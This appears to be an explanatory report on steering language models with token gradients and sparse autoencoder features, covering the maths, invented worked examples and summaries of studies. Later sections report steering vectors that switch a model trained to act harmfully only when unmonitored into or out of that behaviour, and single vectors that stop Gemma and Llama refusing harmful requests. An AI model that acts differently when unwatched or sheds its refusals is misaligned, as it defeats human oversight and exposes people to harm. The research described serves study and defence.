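# Steering language models with token gradients and with sparse autoencoder features: strength, and whether the features are unique

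## What are activation steering, token gradients and learned features?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. The prompt and the model's weights (the parameters set by training) stay the same. A researcher adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state partway through the computation. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration. Without steering, the model continued the words "I hate you because" with an insult. It continued them with a declaration of love after the researchers added a vector computed from the words "Love" and "Hate".

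Researchers get steering vectors from several sources. One is a gradient, which measures how much the score of a chosen word changes when each number in the model's internal state changes slightly. Another is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, each of which may stand for a concept.

### One prompt through a transformer

The models in this report are transformers. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. It then holds one vector per token position at every layer. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position. Its length, d, is 512 in Pythia-70M (a small research model), 1,600 in GPT-2-XL, and tens of thousands in some large models.

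Each layer makes two additions to the vector at each position. Its attention heads bring in information from that position and earlier ones, which is how the vector at "is" comes to carry something about France. Its feed-forward block then works on each position separately. If h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ, then

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so a vector added halfway through the model becomes part of the input to every later layer. The stream also has no preferred axes, because the model would behave identically if we rotated the whole space and changed the weight matrices to match. So there is little reason to expect the 37th number in an activation to mean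 anything by itself, and researchers look for meaningful directions, each a combination of many coordinates.

After the last layer the model normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe, this gives every token a score, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

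p_w = exp(z_w) / Σ exp(z_u)

Here z_w is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. Adding 1 to one token's logit without changing the others multiplies its odds against any other token by e, about 2.7. The model samples a token, such as "Paris", from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

### The steering equation

Steering intervenes in the middle of this. At a chosen layer and position, the researcher replaces the activation h with

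h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering coefficient, is the number that multiplies it. A negative α pushes the other way. The experimenter has four things to choose: the layer, the positions, v and α.

The best layer varies with the model and the vector, and researchers usually find it by trying them all. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this for two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 Chat. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Turner and colleagues found the peak at layer 6 for a vector that made GPT-2-XL talk about weddings. Researchers also differ in the positions where they add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every position after the user's prompt, while Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving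 Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, add it at every position.

A coefficient of 5 can describe pushes of very different sizes in two papers, because the size of the push depends on the length of v as well as on α. Doubling v and halving α, for example, leaves the product unchanged. Useful strength also has a limit. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers made the generated text worse. Almost any vector will disturb the output if it is long enough, so a fair test compares v with a random vector of the same length, as *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) does.

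### Three sources of a steering vector

The simplest source is subtraction. Turner and colleagues ran their model on one prompt and on its opposite, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. Two prompts can differ in many incidental ways, so Panickssery and colleagues average over many pairs, and call the method contrastive activation addition. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows a certain behaviour, the other with the letter of the opposite answer. For N pairs,

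v = (1/N) Σ [h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)]

where h(x⁺) and h(x⁻) are the activations at the answer letter in the two prompts. What the prompts share largely cancels, and the quirks of single questions tend to average out. The result is the mean activation on examples with the property minus the mean on examples without it, hence the general name, difference in means. (Chalnev and colleagues also use the name contrastive activation addition, but they average over all token positions and not only at an answer letter.) On the larger Llama model, adding the vector for corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept modification, raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The vector for sycophancy did much less. The probability of the sycophantic answer went from 0.63 to 0.60 when the researchers added the vector, which is the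 wrong direction, and to 0.56 when they subtracted it. A sensible recipe for v does not guarantee that v does what its label promises.

A token gradient can be computed without contrasting examples. It is the derivative of one token's logit, say that of "Paris", with respect to h. Each of its d numbers is the rate at which the logit changes as the corresponding number in h changes, so the gradient is a vector in the same space as h. It points in the direction in which a very small step raises the logit fastest. Interpretability researchers use gradients more often to measure than to steer. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, present them as a measure of how sensitive a prediction is to each part of the input. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) instead steers with the gradient by using it as v. This requires only a single derivative, unlike an older family of techniques,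 reviewed by Turner and colleagues, that use gradient descent to search for a steering vector over many steps. A token gradient is also specific to one token and one piece of text, whereas a difference in means pools many texts.

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features from a very large number of activations, without labels, a contrast or a target token. The researcher then looks through the dictionary for an entry that seems to match the concept. In the best-known case, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found an entry that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers forced its value to ten times the highest they had observed, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

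### Superposition and interference

The case for learning a dictionary rests on the hypothesis that models represent properties, such as "this text is in French", as directions in activation space. These properties are called features. Under this hypothesis, when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. But a space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly has to keep track of far more than 512 or 1,600 properties.

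*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies a way round this limit. The number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, d, so a network that allows a little overlap can represent more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition. The paper demonstrates it in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

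The pentagon also shows the drawback of superposition, which is interference between features. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.31 (the measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles). If one feature is fully present and its neighbour is absent, a reading along the neighbour's direction is still 0.31. A threshold can filter out small false readings so long as few features are present at once, which is why superposition is worthwhile when features are rare.

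Because of interference, steering toward one concept also affects, less strongly, every concept whose direction overlaps with the first concept's direction. For example, if two features have directions of length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding the first direction with a coefficient of 10 also shifts the reading along the second by 3. Gong and colleagues deliberately use this effect by steering along directions that have no obvious relation to a target concept but overlap with its direction.

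Elhage, Hume and colleagues called it very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real language models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) repeats the set-up with 100 features in 20 hidden units, and points out that measuring superposition exactly requires knowing the true features. The experimenter builds these features into a toy model, but nobody has a list of them for a real one.

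### How a sparse autoencoder works

If each activation is the sum of a few directions from a long list, then it may be possible to work out the list from the activations alone. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried this on small Pythia models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. The encoder computes a value for each of m units, where m is usually much larger than d:

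f_i(h) = ReLU(w_i · h + b_i)

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so each unit is either off or on to some degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the units that are on:

ĥ = b_dec + Σ f_i(h) d_i

The vector d_i is the decoder direction of unit i, and researchers use it as v. Many papers call the units themselves "features", but "latents" is safer because it leaves open whether a unit corresponds to anything the language model represents.

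Training adjusts the encoder and decoder while the language model stays frozen. In the version that Templeton and colleagues use, it minimises the average over many activations of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i(h) ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every latent that is on. Without this penalty, an autoencoder with so many units could copy its input using an arbitrary mixture of latents, and the individual directions need not mean anything. The constant λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. The factor ‖d_i‖, the length of the decoder direction, prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every f_i and lengthening every d_i to compensate, which would not increase sparsity.

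The vector w_i determines when a latent is active, and d_i determines what it adds to the reconstructed activation. Cunningham and colleagues forced the two to be the same vector, but Templeton and colleagues let them differ, so a latent may detect a concept along one direction and add to the reconstruction along another.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, note that this kind of penalty shrinks the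 values of the latents as well as switching latents off. Later variants, which still supply decoder directions, either learn a threshold below which a latent stays off (JumpReLU) or keep a fixed number of latents for each input (TopK).

The Golden Gate experiment also fits the steering equation. Templeton and colleagues clamped the latent, meaning that they held it at a set value c. If the part of h that the autoencoder fails to rebuild is left in place, clamping is equivalent to adding (c − f_i(h)) d_i to h. So v is the decoder direction d_i, and α is c − f_i(h), which changes from token to token.

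### Two open questions

A token gradient and a decoder direction can take the same place in the steering equation, so we can compare how much each changes the output. Gong and colleagues report that steering with token gradients had roughly ten times the effect of steering along SAE directions in Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. Both models are small, and the size of the gap depends on how one measures the effect and sets α for each kind of vector.

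The other question is whether an SAE's features are identifiable, meaning that the data and the training objective determine a single dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the latents. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations from few latents, and Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that this is different from recovering the features a model really uses. A second SAE, trained on the same activations from a different random start, might reconstruct them equally well with different directions. Gong and colleagues suggest that some of their odder results may be due to a degree of arbitrariness in SAE features. If many dictionaries fit equally well, a weak effect from one decoder direction may reflect the dictionary that training produced rather than how the model represents the concept.

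## How does a gradient become a steering vector?

A token gradient takes the place of v in the steering equation. Write g_t for the gradient of token t's logit, z_t, with respect to the activation h:

g_t = (∂z_t/∂h_1, …, ∂z_t/∂h_d)

If the first entry is 0.02, raising h_1 by a small amount ε raises the logit by about 0.02ε. Backpropagation, which is also used to compute gradients in training, computes all d entries with one forward and one backward pass through the model.

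### From the logit back to the activation

The last layer is the simplest case. Let h_L be the final activation and W_t the unembedding vector of token t. Without normalisation, the token's logit z_t would equal W_t · h_L, and its gradient with respect to h_L would be W_t for every prompt.

Normalisation complicates this slightly. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its root mean square, s, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, γ. Differentiating through both steps gives

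g_t = (1/s) [a_t − (a_t · ĥ) ĥ], where a_t = γ ⊙ W_t

Here ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, and ĥ is h_L rescaled to length 1. The factor 1/s makes the gradient shorter when the activation is long, because normalisation will shrink anything that the researcher adds. The subtracted term removes the part of a_t that points along the activation itself. Stretching h_L does not change its normalised value, so it cannot change any logit. (LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, and this rules out one more direction.)

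A change made at an earlier layer ℓ has to pass through the remaining layers first. For small changes, the Jacobian J describes what happens on the way. It is a d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column k is the rate at which the i-th number of h_L changes as the k-th number of h_ℓ changes. A small change δ at layer ℓ therefore arrives at the last layer as Jδ, and the logit changes by the dot product of Jδ with the last-layer gradient. Rearranging that product gives

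g_t at layer ℓ = Jᵀ (g_t at layer L)

The transpose Jᵀ maps a direction at the output back to the direction at layer ℓ that produces it. Backpropagation does this one layer at a time without writing out J, which would have about 17 million entries in a model with d = 4,096. *J-Comm* (2026), which uses such directions to pass information between language model agents, simplifies the normalisation by keeping the gain γ, leaving out the subtracted term and rescaling the final vector to length 1.

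Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of what it adds. Near the end of the model, few layers remain, so J is close to the identity and g_t is close to its last-layer form. Further back, g_t and its last-layer form can point in quite different directions. For example, an early direction that represents "France" might raise the logit of "Paris" because later layers look up the capital, even if that direction has almost no overlap with the unembedding vector of "Paris".

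Because of attention, the activation at "France" also has a gradient for the token that follows "is". If a researcher adds the same vector at every position, the relevant gradient is the sum of the gradients at those positions.

To predict the effect of steering, g_t has to include the derivatives of the activation functions, the normalisation factors and the attention weights, because a steering vector changes all of them. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) instead treats them as constants for a given input, and reproduces the model's output almost exactly with a linear map. That map is a Jacobian computed without these derivatives, so it doesn't predict the effect of steering.

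### Logits and log-probabilities

Raising a token's logit makes the token more likely only if the logit rises relative to the others. The logarithm of the probability takes this into account:

log p_t = z_t − log Σ exp(z_j)

Its gradient is

∇ log p_t = g_t − Σ p_j g_j

The sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary, including t, so the second term is the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. A direction that raises every logit equally adds to g_t but cancels out of the log-probability gradient. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.4. The log-probability gradient for "Paris" is 0.4 (g_Paris − g_Lyon), which pushes away from "Lyon" as much as toward "Paris". This gradient also shrinks toward zero as the probability of "Paris" approaches 1, while g_Paris may stay large.

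Software usually computes the gradient of the loss, −log p_t, which points toward lower p_t, so steering toward t means subtracting it. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, take this gradient at the position where the model is about to predict the target, and one of their methods averages the difference between two targets' gradients over many examples. The target does not have to appear in the text, whereas a difference in means for two continuations of the same prompt is zero until the differing tokens appear.

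### What a small step can achieve

Let u be a vector of length 1, and add αu to the activation. For small α,

change in z_t ≈ α (g_t · u) = α ‖g_t‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between u and the gradient. The cosine is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only when u points along g_t. For small steps, then, no direction of equal length raises the token's logit more than the gradient does. The same argument favours ∇ log p_t if the aim is to raise the log-probability.

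The table shows an example with invented numbers. The activation has 768 dimensions, the gradient has length 0.5, and α is 4. In the last column, the token starts with a probability of 1%, and the other logits stay fixed.

| Direction of the step | Cosine with the gradient | Logit shift | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 2.0 | 6.9% |
| SAE decoder direction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2% |
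| Typical random direction | about 0.036 | about 0.07 | 1.1% |

A random direction in a model of width d typically has a cosine with the gradient of about 1/√d in size, positive or negative, which is 0.036 when d is 768. A decoder direction with a cosine of 0.1 is therefore almost three times better aligned with the gradient than chance, but still ten times weaker than the gradient. A gap like the tenfold one that Gong and colleagues report needs no special explanation if the effect is measured on the gradient's own token.

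The values in the table are for vectors of length 1. The raw gradient has length 0.5, so the same α would give a shift of only 1.0.

The guarantee also covers only the token that the gradient was computed for. A decoder direction that made the model write in French would raise the logits of thousands of tokens, and its cosine similarity with any one token's gradient could be small.

### Why large steps behave differently

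To match the gradient's shift of 2.0, the decoder direction in the table would need α = 40 if the logit kept changing at the same rate. It generally does not, because the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. Including the next term in the expansion gives

change in z_t ≈ α (g_t · u) + ½ α² c_u

where c_u, the curvature along u, is the second derivative of the logit in that direction. Suppose the curvature is −0.1 along the gradient and +0.05 along the decoder direction (again, both numbers are invented). At α = 4 the gradient still wins, with a shift of 1.2 against 0.6. At α = 8 it loses, with 0.8 against 2.0.

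One remedy is to measure the gradient at several points between the unsteered and the fully steered activation. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of refusal, averages the gradients at steadily increasing steering coefficients and uses the average to estimate how much each connection inside the model contributes to the steering effect.

Changes in other tokens' logits can also make the first-order formula inaccurate. For example, if a step raises the logit of a rare target token by 2 and that of a competitor with probability 0.5 by 3, leaving the rest alone, the formula predicts that the target's log-probability will rise by 0.5, because the probability-weighted average of the other shifts is 1.5. The exact softmax calculation gives a fall of 0.36, because the competitor's weight in that average increases as its probability rises.

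In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) split the second derivative of the target token's loss into a part from the softmax and a part from curvature in the later layers. Along a direction u, the softmax part equals the variance of g_j · u across tokens, weighted by their probabilities. It is large when a step along u changes the logits of likely tokens by very different amounts.

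In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they then took difference-in-means vectors and isolated each vector's component in the 15 directions of strongest curvature. This component made up only 1–5% of the vector's squared length. When they steered with it alone, the wrong token was ahead of the right one on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the model, behaviour and layer. The paper compares the two tokens after steering, so this rate can include inputs where the wrong token was already ahead. Subtracting the component from the original vector improved open-ended generation in all 25 settings they tried.

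Normalisation also limits the effect of a large step. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that if αv is added at every position, then as α grows the logits converge to the unembedding matrix applied to the normalised steering vector alone. Each layer takes a normalised copy of the residual stream as input, so its output stays bounded as αv grows, and almost nothing of the prompt remains by the final normalisation. With RMSNorm, the best direction for raising the logit of t therefore changes from g_t for a very small step to a_t, the unembedding vector with the gain applied, for a very large one. These two directions can differ greatly at an early layer.

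Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyze a simplified model steered with a difference in means. As the steering coefficient α increases, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak before related ones, while the few tokens most strongly tied to the concept rise throughout. The researchers found the same pattern in experiments on eleven language models. The position of the peak also depends on the prompt, so a coefficient that works for one prompt may be too large for another.

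The damage to the model's general predictions grows slowly at first. In the simplified model, the average loss on the training text has an α² term but no linear term, so doubling a small α roughly quadruples the increase in loss. The researchers measured the loss of real models on a million tokens of web text and saw the expected U-shape around α = 0.

At the strengths people use, the direct path from the steering vector to the unembedding matrix seems to matter a good deal. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) applies the unembedding matrix directly to a steering direction, with no Jacobian, and uses the target token's resulting weight as the direction's score. Across five models, this score correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with how well different concepts could be steered. It predicted the best layer less consistently, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.92.

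### One prompt's gradient or an average

A gradient from a single prompt is the best small step for that prompt. To get one vector for many prompts, a researcher can average their gradients, which gives the best small step for the mean logit. A step along the average raises each prompt's logit less than an equal step along that prompt's own gradient, because the parts of the gradients that differ between prompts cancel. As an invented example, suppose every gradient has length 0.5 and any two have a cosine similarity of 0.2. The average over many prompts then has a length of about 0.22, and a step of 4 along it raises the logit by about 0.9 on average, compared with 2.0 along each prompt's own gradient.

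Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, build a direction for every token in this way. They call the method the Jacobian lens and apply it mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they compute the Jacobian from that layer to the last one and average it over 1,000 prompts, over positions in each prompt and over all later positions that the change can reach. The direction for token t is

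v_t = J̄ᵀ W_t

where J̄ is the averaged Jacobian. This is the formula for g_t with the average in place of one prompt's Jacobian and without the adjustment for the final normalisation. Setting J̄ to the identity gives the logit lens, an older technique that applies the unembedding matrix directly to intermediate activations. Since the average covers later positions, v_t is a direction for saying the word now or at some later point, whereas g_t concerns the next token only.

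Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over prompts because a single prompt's Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to voice a concept with how it is using the concept in that prompt. They steer with the ordinary equation, h + αv_t, and also with a swap, which measures how much of each of two token directions an activation contains and exchanges the amounts. In one test, they asked the model to think of a sport and name it. It answered "Soccer", but after they swapped the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, it answered "Rugby". Over 14 categories, swaps brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

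These directions are built from effects on output words, so it is not very surprising that they can change output words. In a more informative experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and added the direction for "lightning" while it processed the user's message. The word "lightning" appeared when the model reported the thought, but not earlier in its reply.

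An average of Jacobians may look like none of the Jacobians that went into it. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show this for four open models and work out which directions survive the averaging. The length of J̄u, which says how strongly the lens responds to a unit vector u, is the product of three numbers:

‖J̄u‖ = (average size of the effect) × (consistency across positions) × (consistency across contexts)

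Each consistency lies between 0 and 1. A direction that pushes the output one way in half the contexts and the opposite way in the other half has a context consistency of 0, so it cancels out of the average however strong it is in each context. The averaged vectors therefore work better for stable concepts, such as a document's topic, than for directions whose effect depends on the surrounding text.

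*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence on how much the choice matters in a model that takes images as input. The researchers connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters. They computed the Jacobian direction for "cat", averaged it over 23 images, and added it at the positions that held a picture of a dog. The added vector was 20% as long as the average activation there. In at least 22 of 24 trials (12 images, two layers each), the logit of "cat" rose above that of "dog". Directions computed for a single image or position steered more strongly where steering already worked, but did not help where it failed. In smaller systems built on Qwen3 models, some directions could be used to identify what was in the picture but did not change the answer at any strength. The researchers steered image positions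 rather than text, which is unusual.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) takes a middle course, sorting the activations at each layer into eight clusters and averaging the Jacobian separately within each, so that Jacobians from dissimilar contexts do not cancel each other. It uses these averages to look for backdoors, not to steer.

### Jacobians between layers

A Jacobian can supply steering vectors even without a target token. If M is the Jacobian from one layer to a later one, the unit vector u that maximizes ‖Mu‖ is M's top right singular vector. This is the direction in which a small change at the first layer changes the later layer most. One can find it without writing out M by multiplying a random vector by M and then by Mᵀ, rescaling the result, and repeating until it stops changing.

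This finds sensitive directions but does not show what they do, so the researcher has to steer with each one and read the output. The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary, so the researcher has to try both u and −u. The sharply curved directions in Azizi and colleagues' experiments show that a strong effect is not necessarily useful.

### Searching for a vector in many steps

Because the gradient changes along the way, one can replace a single long step with several short ones and recompute the gradient after each. This lets the path follow the curvature but requires another forward and backward run per step. Drechsel and Herbold name Plug and Play Language Models (Dathathri and colleagues, 2020) among the earlier methods that used activation gradients to control a model while it ran. Such methods work on the current text and do not produce a vector that can be reused for other prompts.

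Researchers can get a reusable vector by optimising v itself. They start with a zero or random vector, add it to the activations, measure the probability of a chosen output, and adjust v by gradient steps until the probability stops improving. If v starts at zero and the output is a single token, the first step follows that token's log-probability gradient. *COLD-Steer* (2026) describes two methods that need many labelled examples and several passes through them: BiPO, which learns one constant vector, and ReFT, which learns a small function of the activation.

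A single example is sometimes enough to produce a steering vector that works on other prompts. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* optimises vectors to raise or lower the probability of a whole target sequence on one prompt. One experiment used a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmful actions only when the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. The best vector was optimised on a prompt where the model behaved well. Adding it made the model choose the harmful action on 93.4% of the test prompts where it had behaved well without steering, and subtracting it made the model choose the harmless action on 83.4% of those where it had not.

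Results varied widely with the training example. Of 24 vectors meant to stop Gemma-2-2B-it from refusing harmful requests, the best succeeded on 96.9% of test requests, but only three passed 70%. The best vector was picked by its score on those same requests. A single vector for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with settings chosen on a handful of separate prompts, reached 93.1%, which is better evidence that one can find a good vector in advance. The same post compares this approach with MELBO, which optimises vectors without a target output. MELBO can find behaviours that nobody thought to look for, but its developers went through 32 vectors to find two that stopped refusals.

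## How does a learned feature become a steering vector, and why do many steer weakly?

A token gradient is computed from the token's logit, so a small enough step along it is certain to raise that logit. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, which doesn't guarantee that a step along one of its decoder directions will raise a particular token's logit. Researchers find out what a decoder direction does to the output by steering with it.

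### Choosing a latent

Most researchers choose a latent by looking at what activates it. They read the passages that activate it most strongly, or have a language model label latents from such passages and then search the labels for the concept they want. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a more systematic method. The researcher runs the SAE on examples with and without a property, picks the latents whose activations differ most between the two sets, and adds or suppresses their directions.

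The steering vector is the decoder direction d_i, usually rescaled to length 1. Some latents have values up to 5 and others up to 50, so researchers often set the steering coefficient to a multiple of the latent's highest observed value.

### Adding and clamping

Adding αd_i pushes every token by the same amount. Clamping the latent to c pushes each token by (c − f_i(h)) d_i, which is smaller where the latent is already active. Suppose the latent's value is 0 at one token and 6 at another. Adding 8 pushes both tokens by 8, for totals of 8 and 14, while clamping to 8 pushes the first by 8 and the second by 2.

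The difference between adding and clamping grows once steering begins to work. The model writes about the concept, and its own words activate the latent. Adding the vector then adds to that activation, while clamping holds the total steady. When the aim is to remove a concept, clamping its latent to zero changes only the tokens where the latent is active, whereas subtracting a fixed multiple of d_i also changes tokens where the concept is absent.

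Clamping a latent sets the value that the decoder uses, but the encoder may compute a different value from the steered activation. If we add αd_i to the activation and run the encoder again, the latent's input rises by α(w_i · d_i), which equals α only if w_i · d_i = 1. The inputs to other latents also change if their encoder vectors are not orthogonal to d_i. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) compares ways of setting steering strength, including one that aims for a chosen change in the value the encoder computes. No method was best on every measure. Scaling the steering vector to the typical size of the residual stream gave the best average score, while using a fixed strength produced large changes more often.

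### What reconstruction error does

An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly. Let e = h − ĥ be the part it misses. A researcher who edits a latent, decodes, and puts the result in place of the original activation gets

h′ = h + (c − f_i(h)) d_i − e

Setting the latent to c and passing on the decoded activation steers with the decoder direction d_i, but it also removes the reconstruction error e at every token. The output can therefore change even when c equals the latent's natural value. Adding e back after decoding prevents this. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) pass on the decoded activation without adding e back.

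The reconstruction error can be large. An error that accounts for 20% of an activation's squared length is about 45% as long as the activation, which is similar in length to a strong steering vector. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) measures the damage by replacing activations with their reconstructions, without steering, and computing the KL divergence between the model's original and new output probabilities (zero when they are identical). *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which steers the image model CLIP, does not steer on images that the SAE reconstructs badly.

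### The Eiffel Tower in Llama

Outsiders cannot repeat the Golden Gate experiment exactly, because Anthropic has not released Claude 3 Sonnet's weights. A replication on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller open model, used the Eiffel Tower instead. The SAE for layer 15, near the middle of the model, had one latent that clearly responded to the tower, and its highest recorded activation was 4.77.

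The right strength depended on the prompt. With a coefficient of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, and with 11 it produced repetitive nonsense. When the prompt asked for business ideas, a coefficient of 8 had no obvious effect, but at 11 the model mentioned the tower. Coefficients above 20 almost always produced nonsense. Templeton and colleagues used strengths up to ten times the highest recorded value, which would be about 48 here. It is unclear why their model still worked at such high strengths.

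A sweep over 50 prompts put the best coefficient at roughly half the length of a typical activation at that layer. A language model then graded the answers to 400 prompts from 0 to 2 on three criteria. The steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. (Simply asking for the tower in the system prompt worked much better.)

Clamping the latent at the same strength increased mentions of the tower without reducing the other two scores, possibly because later parts of the model counteract an added vector and clamping limits this. The experiment did not test this explanation. AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, had found that adding the vector worked better on Google's Gemma models, so which method works better may depend on the model or the concept.

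A concept can also be spread over several latents, so that steering with one uses only part of it. The search turned up 19 latents for the tower across seven layers. Steering with eight of them at once, each with its own tuned coefficient, was barely better than steering with one. The eight may have been redundant, though the scores were noisy enough that the tuning could have missed a better combination.

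### Why a latent can detect a concept without producing it

Neither term of the SAE loss depends on what the model does with the activation afterwards. This also holds for versions such as the one in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), whose sparsity term counts the active latents. Giving a latent to a direction that accounts for much of the activation therefore lowers the loss even if later layers ignore that direction, and a direction that strongly affects the output may get no latent if it accounts for little of the activation.

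In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random vectors to activations in GPT-2 and measured the change in the model's prediction loss. The change correlated only weakly with the vector's length, and it could vary by as much as three orders of magnitude depending on the vector's direction. Yet SAE training treats two errors of the same length as equally bad. An estimate from the gradient predicted the change better than length did, especially for small vectors and in later layers.

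A latent can affect the output without producing the concept in its label. Chalnev and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma-2-2B that is active on the names of months when they follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its decoder direction makes the model write the digits of years, which makes sense because a year often comes next in a date. Another latent, active on the word "say", makes a latent for "hello" more active. In both cases the label correctly describes what activates the latent, but not what steering with it does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gives the same warning about labels based on the passages that activate a latent most strongly.

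Some latents may have no recognisable word at either their input or their output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a latent can direct attention by changing which earlier text its position attends to, or how much later positions attend to it. Adding such a latent's direction might change the output a lot in one text and hardly at all in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which the effect of steering varied between prompts and was sometimes the opposite of the one intended.

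Statistical scores computed from activations have the same weakness as labels. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected the directions with the largest coefficients on such a score and steered a small amount forward and backward along each. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect, and they had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases across the four settings tested. Selecting for large coefficients favors overestimated ones, so the gap could be smaller for an average direction.

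### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues measure the distinction between detecting and producing with two metrics. Both use a list of 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction, d_i, seems to promote. They apply the logit lens to d_i and keep the highest-scoring tokens.

The input score measures whether these tokens also activate the latent. For each latent, the researchers took 20 to 100 sentences that activate it strongly and recorded the token with the highest activation in each. The input score is the share of the recorded tokens that appear in the list of 20.

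The output score measures whether steering makes the listed tokens more likely. The researchers gave the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and increased the latent by ten times the highest latent activation on that prompt. They then took the highest-ranked token from the list and computed

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where r is the token's rank among all tokens, p is its probability, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. Gemma-2 has about 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so even a token ranked 1,000th has a first factor above 0.99. In practice, the score is close to the rise in the probability of the best listed token.

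They computed both scores for 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 latents in all. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Latents in between tended to score low on both, as one would expect if many of them do intermediate work such as directing attention. Only a few latents scored high on both.

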